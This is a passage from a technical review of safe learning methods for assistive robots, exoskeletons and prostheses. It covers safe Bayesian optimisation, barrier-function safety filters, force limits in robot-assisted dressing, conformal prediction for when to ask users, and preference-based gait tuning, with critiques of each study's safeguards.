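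StageOpt also struggles when each setting consists of many numbers. There are so many possible combinations that each trial gives little information about most of them, and the safe set barely grows. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, tried SafeOpt on an artificial problem with 1,000 numbers per setting, and it could not expand the safe set beyond its starting points. Their own method, HdSafeBO, compresses each setting into fewer numbers and searches near the best safe setting found so far. Its safety guarantee is weaker, requiring only that each setting it tries be safe with at least a chosen probability, α.

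HdSafeBO speeds up its search by replacing the pessimistic score with an optimistic one, the estimate plus β times the uncertainty. With β at 2, the setting that StageOpt rejected in the example passes with an optimistic score of 0.8 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.2. Even a setting with an estimate of −0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.3 passes, with a score of 0.1. Wei and colleagues note that the optimistic rule is permissible only when α is below 50%. In their experiments they set β to 2, and by their formula this guarantees only that each setting has at least a 2.3% chance of being safe.

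In practice, HdSafeBO did far better than that. Wei and colleagues tested it on one person with paraplegia, using electrodes implanted at the spinal cord to try to activate particular leg muscles without activating others. The patient first had 132 trials of settings that therapists commonly use, then 504 more trials in a month. HdSafeBO chose the settings for 441 of the 504. Control improved for seven of the eight target muscles. Three of HdSafeBO's settings, or about 0.7%, were rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but they caused no pain or physical damage.

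Precautions outside the proof contributed a good deal to that low rate. The team restricted the search to electrode combinations consistent with clinical experience, therapists supervised every trial, and each stimulus lasted 0.8 seconds. Wei and colleagues warn that the method's optimism could lead to more unsafe decisions on a completely unexplored problem.

Both the patient and the therapists also gave safety scores. This partly guards against under-reporting, since a therapist can see a leg jerk that the patient does not feel. A score based on pain alone would have missed all three unsafe settings. A therapist's score helps less with harms that only the patient can sense.

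Both devices are stimulators rather than robots, but the tests are relevant to care robots because they use the same learning loop, in which the person who could be hurt helps to judge the result. Researchers have used related preference methods to tune how exoskeletons walk. A bad exoskeleton setting can throw its wearer off balance, whereas the patient in the second test sat in a wheelchair during each short stimulus. Neither test shows what would happen if a trial could cause a fall.

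### Reporting a crash

Many people find it easier to say which of two trials they preferred than to score either. CrashPBO, Menn and colleagues' method, learns from such comparisons and also lets the user report any trial as a crash. A crash can be any unwanted behaviour, including a trial that worked but that the user strongly disliked. The software records the crashed setting as worse than every setting that has not crashed. If ten settings have not crashed, one crash report adds ten comparisons, which steer the search away from settings near the crashed one.

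In tests on mathematical functions, where about half of all possible settings counted as crashes, the share of trials that crashed fell from 30% to 11%. Menn and colleagues then tried the method on a motor that had to swing a pendulum upright, with a person judging the attempts. Without crash reports, 8 out of 20 attempts failed, compared with 4 out of 20 with them. After the team added a weight to the pendulum, 8 attempts failed without the reports and 6 with them. The other machines were a quadcopter doing backflips and a small self-balancing robot on one wheel, so no person's body was at risk in these tests.

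CrashPBO has no safety guarantee. It learns that a setting is bad only after a crash, and it assumes that the system can recover. This is reasonable for a quadcopter, which can fly again after a reset, but an older person may never fully recover from a fall. The method therefore suits care robots when the worst trial would be merely unpleasant or when other safeguards already rule out injury.

Still, a method whose safety guarantee rests on false assumptions may be less useful than a simple method with no guarantee. Menn and colleagues ran SafeOpt on the same mathematical functions. It rarely crashed when its model of the function was correct, but it explored so little that its settings were no better than those found by random search. When the model was wrong, SafeOpt crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO. The team traced these crashes to the rough guesses about the model that SafeOpt's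 users have to make in practice.

### Checking every command

Safe exploration treats each trial as a separate choice. But where a moving arm can go next depends on its current position and speed, so a setting may be safe in one position and dangerous in another. To handle this, engineers often add a safety filter, a separate component that checks each command and changes or blocks it if it would break a fixed limit.

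One way to design a filter is with a control barrier function. This is a formula whose value is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter limits how fast the value may fall, and the limit tightens as the value approaches zero. For an arm near a face, the value could be the distance to the face minus a margin of 5 cm. If the filter lets the value fall by no more than its current size each second, the rule becomes:

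speed towards the face ≤ (distance − 5 cm) ÷ 1 second

At 15 cm from the face, the arm may approach at no more than 10 cm per second. At 10 cm the limit is 5 cm per second, at 6 cm it is 1 cm per second, and at 5 cm the arm must stop. If the learnt policy commands 30 cm per second at a distance of 15 cm, the filter reduces the command to 10 cm per second. Even if the policy always commands full speed, the arm gets no closer than the 5 cm margin. Under such a policy, an arm starting at 15 cm would be 8.7 cm from the face after one second and 5.5 cm after three.

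The proof is useful for a learning robot because it does not depend on the policy. It holds before and after every update, however badly the robot has misunderstood its user. An engineer can test the filter once and leave it alone while the rest of the software changes.

The safety guarantee depends on the sensors, the motors and the person's movement. If the camera overestimates the distance by 3 cm, the arm will stop 2 cm from the face instead of 5. The rule limits how fast the gap closes, which is the sum of the arm's speed and the user's. If the user leans forward at 8 cm per second, the arm may approach at only 2 cm per second when the gap is 15 cm, and must back away at 3 cm per second when it is 10 cm. A filter that assumes a still face would let the arm keep approaching at 5 cm per second at that distance. The motors must also be able to slow the arm as fast as the rule requires.

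A greater difficulty is that many care robots are supposed to touch people. With a 5 cm margin, a fork never reaches the mouth. Even without the margin, the permitted speed falls to zero as the fork approaches. A fork that started 15 cm away would be 2 cm away after two seconds and 1 mm away after five, and in theory it would never arrive. Turning the filter off for the last few centimetres would remove the protection when the user needs it most. Designers have to limit something else, such as contact force, as some feeding arms do near the face.

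### Dressing a person who moves

A robot that helps someone dress is in contact with them almost the whole time, often only through the cloth. It can hurt them without touching their skin, for example by pulling on a sleeve that has caught on a thumb. *Deep Haptic Model Predictive Control for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2017) presents a controller that predicts how much force each possible movement would apply to the person and favours movements that keep the force low. Its developers trained the prediction model in simulation, so that its early mistakes could not hurt anyone, and then used the controller to help ten people into one sleeve of a hospital gown.

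A robot can keep its average force low and still reach a dangerous peak. The dressing system in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023) aims to keep the force below a fixed threshold at every moment. Its vision-based policy proposes movements, and a second model, trained on force data, rejects any it predicts will exceed the threshold. Because this safety filter relies on a learnt model, a wrong prediction can let through a movement that exceeds it. The system's developers also assumed that the person would hold their arm still, which many people who need help with dressing cannot do for long.

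Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, dropped the assumption that the arm stays still. They argue that rejecting every forceful movement may not help complete the task. For instance, if a sleeve snags at the elbow and only a firm pull will free it, a robot with a strict force limit will be stuck. During training, their robot instead loses points for excessive force and gains points for getting the sleeve further up the arm.

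Researchers first trained a robot's dressing policy in simulation with still arms, then retrained it on 192 dressing trials with eight people aged 21 to 29, who moved their arms in eight different ways. In another 264 trials with 12 participants, the robot covered an average of 85% of the arm and did much better than earlier methods.

A penalty, however, discourages force without setting a maximum, as a threshold would. Suppose a robot earns one point for each centimetre of progress and loses 0.2 points for each newton of force. It will pull 10 newtons harder whenever the predicted gain from doing so is more than two centimetres, and it will use any amount of force if the predicted progress is large enough. Good results in 264 trials suggest that the penalty was reasonable for those participants, but they do not establish an upper limit on the force.

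Both approaches rely on imperfect force measurements. Force-Constrained Visual Policy uses the force at the robot's gripper to approximate the force on the person, but five newtons at the gripper might be spread along a whole sleeve or concentrated on one fingertip. Hao and colleagues calculate force from the effort in the robot arm's joints and smooth the noisy signal with a moving average. Smoothing also flattens short peaks, so a sudden tug can look gentler than it was.

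The robot may also be unable to locate the person's arm, because the sleeve hides it from the camera. Li (2025), in *Personalizing Robot Assistance under Uncertainty about the Human*, developed a method that estimates a region likely to contain the elbow, instead of a single point. It predicts where the elbow could have moved, works out where it could be given the pull of the cloth, and keeps the overlap. Li proves that, under the method's assumptions, the region contains the elbow's true position at every step with high probability. On recordings of real dressing, the region contained the elbow 88% of the time when the arm started bent, 92% when it started straight and 97% when it started lowered. One of the standard methods produced smaller regions, but these contained the elbow only 62% to 73% of the time.

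A robot that must avoid everywhere the person's arm might be may be unable to dress them at all. Li calls this freezing and proposes a broader definition of safety, under which the robot must either avoid contact or ensure that any contact is low-impact. The planner learns how the person moves and predicts a range of possible positions and velocities for the hand. It may steer the gripper into those positions only if the gripper's velocity would keep a collision gentle at every predicted hand velocity.

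In dressing tasks, the new planner cut the time needed by 78% compared with a planner that avoided all contact. The benefit depended on how tight the garment was. In one set of runs, it was much faster when the gripper had to stay within 8 or 8.5 cm of the arm, but only slightly faster when the gripper could move 9 cm away.

The planner also has a proof that it keeps the person safe with high probability, provided that a backup controller can always keep them safe. That condition is hard to meet once someone's arm is in the sleeve. In the dressing experiment, the planner also assumed that the shoulder would stay still and that the arm would not bend. A single spasm in someone with spasticity could violate both assumptions. Someone must also choose the limit on how hard the robot may bump the person, because the proof does not determine it. A bump that is barely noticeable on a healthy arm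 may hurt an inflamed shoulder.

### When to ask the user

A robot that is unsure what the user wants can ask, but asking too often tires the user, and asking too rarely leaves mistakes uncorrected. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding when to ask. The designers start with past cases in which somebody confirmed what the user wanted, and for each case they note the probability the robot had assigned to that goal.

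Suppose there are 99 such occasions, and the designers want the robot to consider the true goal at least 90% of the time. They rank the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 90th as a cut-off. On each new occasion, the robot lists every goal whose probability is at or above the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 30%. If the robot gives the left cup 80% and the right cup 20%, it lists only the left cup and fetches it. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, it lists both cups and asks.

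The coverage guarantee is that the list will include the true goal with a probability of at least 90%. It requires only that the new occasion and the old ones be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect how likely the data are. Unlike the theorem for StageOpt, it holds even if the robot's model is wrong.

This makes the method a useful check on overconfidence, even when the designers don't know how often the user presses the wrong button. In the earlier example of a user whose presses were correct only 60% of the time, two presses to the left led the software to give the left cup a probability of 98.8%, when the evidence warranted 69.2%. If the 99 past occasions were all like this and came from the same user, the software would have given the true goal 98.8% on about 68 of them and 1.2% on the other 31 or so. The 90th probability in the ranking would therefore be 1.2%, so both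 cups would make the list and the robot would ask the user.

Now suppose the past occasions came from people whose presses were correct 90% of the time. After two matching presses, the software would have given the true goal a probability of 98.8% on about 98 of the 99 occasions, so the cut-off would be 98.8%. For the user with spasticity, the robot would list only the left cup and fetch it without asking. The list would include the cup the user wanted 69.2% of the time, not 90%.

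The same problem arises when one person changes, so a cut-off set at breakfast, when the user is rested, may be wrong at supper. The designers could calibrate the robot separately for each meal, but each meal would need at least 9 confirmed occasions for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99%. When the robot learns, each update to its model changes the probabilities, so the old cut-off may no longer apply. Users may also signal differently as they get used to the robot.

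Even when nothing changes, the guarantee is only an average. If coverage is 95% for nine users in ten and 45% for the tenth, the average is still 90%. The tenth might well be the user with the most severe impairment, whose signals are least like anyone else's. The guarantee also gives all mistakes equal weight, so bringing the wrong cold drink counts the same as mistakenly bringing a cup of scalding tea.

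Asking helps only if the robot can understand the answer. If the user has to reply with the same two buttons, 40% of the answers will be wrong. Questions work better if the user can answer with a signal they control more reliably, or if the robot repeats the choice back and gives them time to object. If the user has no reliable signal, the robot may have to ask a carer.

### Limits learnt from feedback

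A designer cannot list in advance everything that might upset or hurt a particular user, but a robot can learn a penalty for harmful actions from people's reactions. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that uses this approach to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. The robot chooses which situations to ask about and what kind of feedback to request, based on how informative each kind is, how much effort it requires from the person and how likely the person is to provide it. In simulated tasks, this method reduced side effects at least as well as the alternatives.

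Anand and Saisubramanian's robot treats every action as harmless until feedback shows otherwise, whereas StageOpt treats a setting as unsafe until the data support it. If no one objects to an action, the robot continues to treat it as harmless. This is a sensible way to learn how to act around vases when someone is watching, but it is dangerous for a user who cannot object in time.

Anand and Saisubramanian assume that feedback is "immediate and accurate, when available". In three of their four tasks, software generated the feedback and recommended only safe actions. In one kind of feedback, the simulated person chooses the safer of two actions, or picks one at random if both are unsafe, and the robot records the chosen action as acceptable. If a user had to choose between two painful ways of having an arm lifted, a robot could likewise wrongly learn that the chosen one is acceptable.

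The robot also weighs the learnt penalty against extra movement. In the simulations, it loses 10 points for a severe side effect and typically one for each step, so it would accept a severe side effect to avoid a detour of more than ten steps. Designers can raise the penalty, but the robot still applies it only to actions that it has learnt to recognise as harmful.

A penalty of this kind can make a robot more considerate, but it is not an independent safeguard. In the earlier example, the robot's microphone picks up only two in ten protests from a user with a weak voice. If the robot learns both its preferred speed and its speed penalty from those protests, the penalty will be missing in the same eight cases out of ten in which the robot has learnt the wrong speed. Adding a force limit that fails to prevent harm in one case in ten, for reasons unrelated to the microphone, would reduce the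 share of cases in which the robot hurts the user from 80% to 8%.

Dressing robots already separate the two kinds of signal to some extent. Hao and colleagues' robot learns what counts as progress from comparisons between images, many of which a vision-language model labelled. But it penalises force according to a measurement, so a mistaken label about the sleeve does not change the force reading.

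Feedback can also make a fixed limit stricter without undermining it. If a user reports that a permitted force hurts, the robot can lower the limit immediately, and a false report will at worst make the robot slower or less helpful. If the robot also raised the limit whenever the user stopped complaining, a user who could no longer speak would gradually lose their protection. Raising the limit requires evidence other than the user's feedback, such as a clinician's examination.

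## Laboratory experiments with exoskeletons and prostheses

Laboratories often tune exoskeletons and powered prostheses by human-in-the-loop optimisation. The software chooses a setting, such as how hard a hip motor should push and when in the stride, and the wearer walks with it. Sensors measure how the wearer's body responds, or the wearer gives an opinion, and the software uses the result to choose the next setting. The software cannot account for anything the sensors or the wearer's answers leave out, so the choice of measure is very important.

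### Energy use or preference

Engineers most often try to minimise the energy the wearer uses to walk, which they calculate from the oxygen the wearer breathes in and the carbon dioxide they breathe out. *Shaping high-performance wearable robots for human motor and sensory reconstruction and enhancement* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest reduction achieved by this kind of tuning with an ankle exoskeleton is 37.9%. But each setting requires several minutes of breath data, and the long sessions tire people and lead some to drop out.

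Asking wearers what they prefer is much faster than measuring their energy use. In Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues' *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (2026), people looking for a setting they liked spent an average of 18.7 seconds on each one, while later measurements of energy use took four and a half minutes per setting. At those rates, trying 30 settings would take just over nine minutes by preference and two and a quarter hours by energy use.

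Energy use and user preference can disagree. The clearest case is an exoskeleton that does all the walking, such as Atalante, made by the French company Wandercraft. It has 12 motorised joints and walks without crutches, carrying a person whose legs may be paralysed. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) recorded energy use in Atalante and found that it did not indicate which gaits people preferred, because the wearer does not need to make any effort.

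Energy use can also be much the same across settings that feel different. Schäfer and colleagues' participants chose when in each stride the motors at their hips should act. The team then moved each chosen timing earlier or later by up to 8% of a stride, and none of these changes significantly changed the energy saved. The team may have missed small differences, since breath measurements are noisy and only 11 people took part.

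On average, these participants also wanted the motors to switch from pushing the thigh back to pulling it forward 5.5% and 11.6% of a stride later than two earlier studies that minimised energy use would suggest. The team attributes this to people also considering comfort. However, everyone started from the same late setting and moved towards the earlier timings, so some may have stopped too soon.

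Neither measure includes the load on a joint or the chance of a fall. A tuning method that relies on either one needs some other protection against dangerous settings.

### The first preference experiments on Atalante

Tucker and colleagues' learning method, CoSpar, uses the comparison model described earlier, in which people usually choose the option they value more. Before each trial, CoSpar randomly draws one of the preference curves that fit the wearer's answers so far and selects the gait at its highest point. The possible curves differ widely at first, so the gaits it tries do too. As answers accumulate, the curves become more alike and the trials cluster around the wearer's favourite gait.

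Three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials, with 15 possible step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. They decided when to end each trial, said whether they preferred its gait to the previous one, and could ask for a longer or shorter step. CoSpar recorded each request as a preference for the suggested gait over the current one, even if the wearer had never tried the suggested gait.

Afterwards, each participant walked with the gaits that CoSpar rated highest, average and lowest, without knowing which was which, and ranked them. All three participants' rankings matched CoSpar's. If they had ranked the gaits at random, the chance of this would have been 1 in 216. One participant repeated the experiment with two pairs of features, step length with step duration and step length with step width, and the results again agreed.

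The main safeguard was a library of gaits that engineers had calculated in advance to be stable, repeating walks. CoSpar, the learning method, could only choose from this library, so it could not produce a gait that was unstable by design, though it might choose one the wearer disliked. A gait that is stable in a calculation may still fail if the wearer has a spasm or leans suddenly.

A wearer who only compares two gaits cannot report that both were bad. In ROIAL, a later method for the same exoskeleton, the wearer therefore labels each gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good" as well as comparing it with the previous one. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, define "very bad" as feeling so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat the gait. The method is designed to map the wearer's preferences across all gaits except the "very bad" ones, instead of finding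 only the best gait.

Like HdSafeBO, ROIAL uses an optimistic rule. A gait is eligible for the next trial if its estimated value plus 0.45 times the uncertainty is above the boundary for "very bad". ROIAL can therefore select a gait whose estimated value is in the "very bad" range if the uncertainty is large enough.

Li and colleagues argue that methods such as StageOpt, which subtract the uncertainty, are too cautious when people can tolerate an occasional bad gait. That is reasonable if a bad gait means a few uncomfortable steps rather than a fall. However, caution reduced accuracy little in their simulations, where a version that subtracted 0.45 times the uncertainty predicted people's answers about as well as a version that could try anything. The experiment with people still used the optimistic rule.

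Three non-disabled people each completed 30 trials for learning and 10 for checking. The gaits varied in step length, step duration and two kinds of pelvic tilt, which gave 1,750 combinations. All three strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvic tilt, but disagreed about step length and duration.

Most of ROIAL's predictions were within one category of the wearer's label. This is a lenient test, because always predicting "neutral" would also be within one category unless the wearer answered "very bad". The team excluded from the check any gaits that ROIAL predicted would be very bad. This spared the participants, but the team could not use the check to measure how often ROIAL ruled out gaits that people would have liked.

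Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* later described the exoskeleton work as using preferences to optimise comfort and safety. The ROIAL experiment measured whether people felt safe, but not how close they came to falling.

### Preference tuning in 2026

Schäfer and colleagues let the wearer choose the next setting. Their 11 participants, about 23 years old on average, had no gait impairments and had never worn an exoskeleton. While walking on a treadmill, they used a thumbstick to adjust four timings, watched the resulting pattern on a screen and clicked to apply it.

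Participants settled on a preferred pattern after an average of 10.9 minutes, and nobody took longer than 16.2 minutes. Most tried about 30 settings, although one person tried 111. Walking with the preferred pattern took 16.6% less energy than walking with the exoskeleton's assistance off. Schäfer and colleagues estimate that it took 13.1% less energy than walking without the exoskeleton.

The team fixed the peak turning force, or torque, at 12 newton metres, about 17% of what the hip produces when it pushes the leg back in normal walking. The software kept the timings 10% to 40% of a stride apart. Before tuning, participants walked for about five minutes while the assistance gradually increased. These precautions limited how badly even a poor choice by the wearer could turn out.

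People did not search very thoroughly. They changed one timing at a time in 97.5% of cases, and some tried only values earlier than the starting one or only values later than it. They also felt less in control when the exoskeleton helped them, even with settings they had chosen. On a scale from zero to one, their average sense of control was 0.80 with assistance off and 0.49 with it on.

In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used software to choose a hip exoskeleton's settings based on users' preferences. The settings controlled the timing and size of the torque at three points in the stride. Five able-bodied people aged 23 to 27, all familiar with the exoskeleton, tuned it at three treadmill speeds. In each run, the participant compared 20 pairs of settings. A run took about 21 minutes, including a check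 at the end.

During the checks, participants preferred the learnt pattern to a random one 90.7% of the time. Chance alone would have given 50%, so the software had clearly learnt something. But a random pattern is easier to beat than a good one, and participants chose the learnt pattern less often when the random one resembled it.

Liu and colleagues' headline energy saving of 14.5% to 15.4% is relative to walking with the 3.8 kg machine switched off. Compared with walking without the machine, the saving was only 8.6% to 13.0% on the treadmill and 4.5% on an 800-metre outdoor walk. Only two or three of the five participants took part in the tests of how well the assistance worked.

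The team restricted the settings to a range judged safe beforehand. Participants rested for five minutes after every 15 minutes of walking, and each day's session lasted less than two hours. Like ROIAL, the software favoured settings within the permitted range that might work well.

If a participant had no preference, the software recorded one vote for each setting. This left its estimates of the two settings the same on average but reduced their uncertainty. If both settings hurt equally, an honest answer would therefore reduce the uncertainty about two painful settings without recording that either was painful. Adding ROIAL's "very bad" label would solve this problem for wearers who can feel the pain.

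### When a powered leg misreads its wearer

A powered knee prosthesis needs different patterns of force for level ground, ramps and stairs. Its software recognises what the wearer is doing, often from muscle activity, and switches the leg to the matching mode. If it switches to the wrong mode, the leg may step up when the wearer meant to step forward.

Developers usually judge this software by how often it identifies the right mode. *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, a 2021 review, found accuracies from 75% to 99%, but no clear account of how accuracy affects the way people walk. Zhang, Liu and Huang (2012) had already looked at user safety instead of accuracy in *Preliminary Study of the Effect of User Intent Recognition Errors*.

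In a further experiment, announced by NC State (2014), the same researchers programmed an above-knee prosthesis to make errors while people walked with it in the laboratory. According to Medical Design Briefs' *Studying how power prosthetics fail*, they monitored each person's balance and movement and asked how stable the person felt.

Some errors did not disturb the wearer's balance. The Engineer's *Research aims for improvements in powered prosthetics* reports that people noticed errors more when the errors lasted longer or occurred while the person's weight was on the prosthesis. The most noticeable errors also involved a large change in mechanical work, the energy the motor adds to or removes from the movement. Many brief errors go unnoticed, perhaps because they give the motor little time to do unwanted work.

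The danger of an error also depends on which modes the software confuses. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, another review, explains that mistaking level walking for walking up a ramp is often not catastrophic, because the leg behaves similarly in both. Confusing level walking with going down stairs is much more dangerous. Confusing ramps with level ground is also the most common error, according to *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*. An average accuracy score can therefore depend mostly on errors that do little harm.

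The more dangerous errors tend to occur when the wearer changes activities. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* gives the top of a staircase as an example and notes that error rates are much higher during transitions than during steady walking. Since most steps are not transitions, software can perform badly during transitions and still have a high average score.

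Suppose a wearer takes 4,000 steps a day with the prosthesis, of which 100 are transitions, and a clinic has to choose between two recognition programs:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 3,900 steady steps | 39 (1%) | 117 (3%) |
| Errors in 100 transitions | 20 (20%) | 2 (2%) |
| Overall accuracy | 98.5% | 97.0% |

Program A has the better average, but it makes ten times as many errors at transitions. For someone who uses stairs every day, Program B is probably safer. Even so, its two transition errors a day add up to more than 700 a year. *Intuitive and versatile bionic legs* (2024) concludes that daily use requires near-perfect recognition, because people take thousands of steps a day and find errors hard to understand or compensate for.

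The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which Disabled World reprinted, suggests a better way to evaluate recognition software, by its "critical errors" instead of all its errors. Huang, who led the research, told The Engineer that the team would also look for ways to limit the change in mechanical work that an error causes. Such a limit would work like the safety filters described earlier, but it could deprive the wearer of power needed to climb stairs.

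Recognising the right control mode too late can be as bad as recognising the wrong one. In *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses*, Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015) manually switched the leg's mode at different times as five able-bodied people and two people with above-knee amputations moved between types of ground. According to *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, the group found a range of switching times that keeps users safe. This gives the software some leeway, but the range is based on seven people and may not suit everyone.

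The danger of an error also depends on the machine. *Locomotion Mode Recognition with Inertial Signals for Hip Joint Exoskeleton* describes a device with flexible parts and hinges that let the legs move freely sideways. Its developers think a recognition error is unlikely to make the wearer fall, although a lasting mismatch could increase the risk. In their tests, the device took an average of 0.3 to 1 second to recognise a new activity, depending on the transition. A wearer supported by their own legs may barely notice such a delay, but it could be serious for someone whose weight is on a motorised knee.

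### Learning from the body during use

Muscle signals change over time, so software that recognised a person's steps well at first may get worse. *An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition* (2017) tested software that adapts to these changes while the wearer walks. In the first five trials, it was about as accurate as non-adaptive software. As the signals changed in later sessions, the adaptive version quickly recovered its accuracy. The researchers also measured how unstable the wearers felt, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

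Reinforcement learning goes further because it can change the control policy itself. The software tries an action, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. The reward for a powered knee, for example, could increase as the joint's movement came closer to a normal stride. Xia and colleagues warn that the device could apply harmful torque to the wearer during this trial and error. They also question whether normal movement is the right target, because it may not meet the needs of someone with a particular disability.

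According to Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning also needs so much data, and is so unstable during training, that developers usually train it on simulated people. This protects real wearers from the worst early mistakes. However, the simulation has to represent how a person reacts to an unexpected push, and people with weak muscles or spasticity may react very differently from a standard model. The first steps with a real person are therefore still an experiment, even after thousands of hours of simulated walking.

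### How far comfort can stand in for safety

The four preference experiments with exoskeletons were small, and none included a disabled person:

| Experiment | Participants | Amount of testing per person | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues | 3 | 20 trials | Gaits calculated in advance to be stable |
| Li and colleagues | 3 | 40 trials | Stable gaits; avoidance of those expected to be "very bad" |
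| Schäfer and colleagues | 11 | 16 to 111 settings | Fixed peak torque; limits on timing |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 20 comparisons in each tuning run | Preset range; rest breaks |

Even if none of these 22 participants had fallen or been hurt, as many as 13% of similar people could still fall or be hurt, according to the formula for clean runs. The experiments can't be used to estimate this share for patients. Li and colleagues acknowledge that firm conclusions about Atalante require tests with people whose legs are completely paralysed.

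The feedback would also be less complete. A paralysed user who cannot feel a knee twisting may still feel the trunk swaying and prefer a smoother gait, so the software would learn about the swaying but not the twisting.

None of the four experiments tested whether the settings people preferred also reduced the load on their joints or their risk of falling. A wearer might even prefer a riskier gait because it is more comfortable, such as a low, smooth step that catches on a door sill. Zhang and colleagues' method of measuring balance while also asking people how stable they feel would show how often the answers differ from the measurements.

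Short trials also miss harm that develops slowly. A person can notice a badly timed push within 19 seconds, but not a sore that takes an hour to develop. Preferences may also change with experience. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which people's energy savings improved with training until they had walked for about 109 minutes over several days. A setting chosen within 11 minutes may suit a beginner less well a month later. Longer sessions, however, will tire patients, which may affect both their answers and their balance.

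The papers describe their learning methods in far more detail than they describe any harness or handrail. Such equipment affects what an experiment can show, because a person who knows a harness will catch them may accept a bolder gait than they would at home. A harness that takes some of their weight also hides how well they could balance without it.

A treadmill also makes walking unusually regular. Schäfer and colleagues' exoskeleton detected each heel strike through sensors in the treadmill and timed its assistance by the average duration of the last five strides. If those strides took one second each and the wearer then took a 0.8-second stride to avoid an obstacle, a change of torque planned for 44% of the way through the stride would come at 55%. That shift of 11 percentage points is larger than any the team tested, and they measured energy use but not balance.

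## Laboratory experiments with assistive arms

An assistive arm can usually stop and wait safely, whereas an exoskeleton that stops mid-stride may make its wearer fall. Several of the arms in the following experiments pause when the user speaks, chews or steers against them, and some also have a low speed limit. Because an arm can wait, researchers can use slower kinds of feedback, such as whole sentences.

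### Corrections with a joystick

In *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2024) tested ILSA, a shared-autonomy system that changes its control policy after every use. The user pushes a joystick, and a neural network turns the command into a movement of the arm. Before anyone used the system, the team trained the network on 50 simulated movements per task, all in straight lines and without obstacles. The arm was therefore likely to make mistakes in a real kitchen.

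The software constantly compares the direction of the user's command with that of its planned movement. If they are less than 60 degrees apart, the arm makes the planned movement. Otherwise, it pauses briefly to alert the user, then follows the user's command if the user keeps pushing the same way. A user who can hold the joystick steady can therefore overrule the arm, but someone too weak to keep pushing through the pause could not.

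In one task, the arm had to fetch a cup of cereal from under a shelf. It had never encountered a shelf in training, so it rose into the shelf, and the user had to steer it back down. A network trained on the whole path would learn to hit the shelf and then recover. ILSA therefore replaces the detour with a straight line from where the arm's faulty movement began to where the user's correction ended. Tao and colleagues assume the user wanted this path. That is plausible for a shelf overhead, but if the user had steered the arm around a jug, the straight line could go through the jug.

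A network retrained on a few new movements can also lose what it learnt before, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. ILSA's network makes one prediction from the positions of the arm and objects alone, and a final prediction that also uses the joystick command. To preserve older knowledge, the software retrains the first prediction on the simulated movements as well as the new ones, and updates only the part of the network that interprets the scene. In a researcher's tests, versions that learnt only from new data or updated the whole network did poorly when the objects were in very different positions from before.

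Twenty people with no experience of steering robots took part in the main study. The paper does not report whether any had a disability. All twenty used ordinary joystick control. Ten also used ILSA, while the other ten also used a shared-autonomy policy that never changed. With ILSA, the average time to pour cereal fell from 92.1 seconds in the first trial to 47.9 in the fourth, and the time to put a pill bottle in a drawer fell from 82.0 to 52.7 seconds. By the fourth trial, ILSA was significantly faster than the unchanging policy, so practice alone does not explain the improvement.

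Tao and colleagues report times and ratings but not collisions, although the tasks were designed to make an untrained arm run into things. Faster trials may mean that the arm collided less, or that it learnt a shorter path that passes closer to the shelf. The policy also changed after each trial, so each participant tested each version only once, and one trial is too few to show how often a version would fail.

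### Movements that reveal the robot's guess

When ILSA pauses, the user learns that there is a disagreement but not which goal the robot has inferred. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to show the inferred goal through the arm's movement. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, the shortest paths to them look alike until the arm is close. A legible movement exaggerates the difference, for example by swinging early towards the tissue's side if the tissue is the inferred goal.

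The software scores each possible movement as follows and picks the highest:

score = λ × (ln *P*(movement | guessed goal) − ln *P*(movement | likeliest other goal)) − distance left to the guessed goal

The probabilities come from the noisily rational model, applied as if the user had made the movement. The part in brackets is zero if a movement is equally likely for both goals, and about 1.4 if it is four times as likely for the guessed goal. The designers choose λ, and when λ is zero the arm takes the most direct route.

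In a computer simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets. Halfway through, the program paused and they had to say which target it had inferred. They answered correctly in 54% of trials with the direct route, hardly better than guessing, but in 96% with moderately legible movements and 99% with highly legible ones. Some found the highly legible movements too assertive.

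Another 15 people steered a real arm, limited to 5 cm per second, towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible movement reduced their joystick effort by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. They also rated the arm as much more intuitive when it moved legibly.

People can push the joystick less when they see that the arm has identified their goal, but this is risky if the arm is wrong. The software takes full control whenever the user releases the joystick, even if their hand has slipped off. While the user is steering, their share of control still drops from 60% to as little as 20% as the arm nears its guessed goal and its confidence grows.

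In the earlier example of the two cups, this arm would leave the user with spasticity 21% of the control close to the cup at the inflated belief of 98.8%, compared with 51% at the accurate 69.2%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test confident but wrong guesses. Legible movement would probably help a user with a strong grip spot such a mistake sooner, but a user who had lost hold of the joystick could not correct it.

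### Spoken changes during a movement

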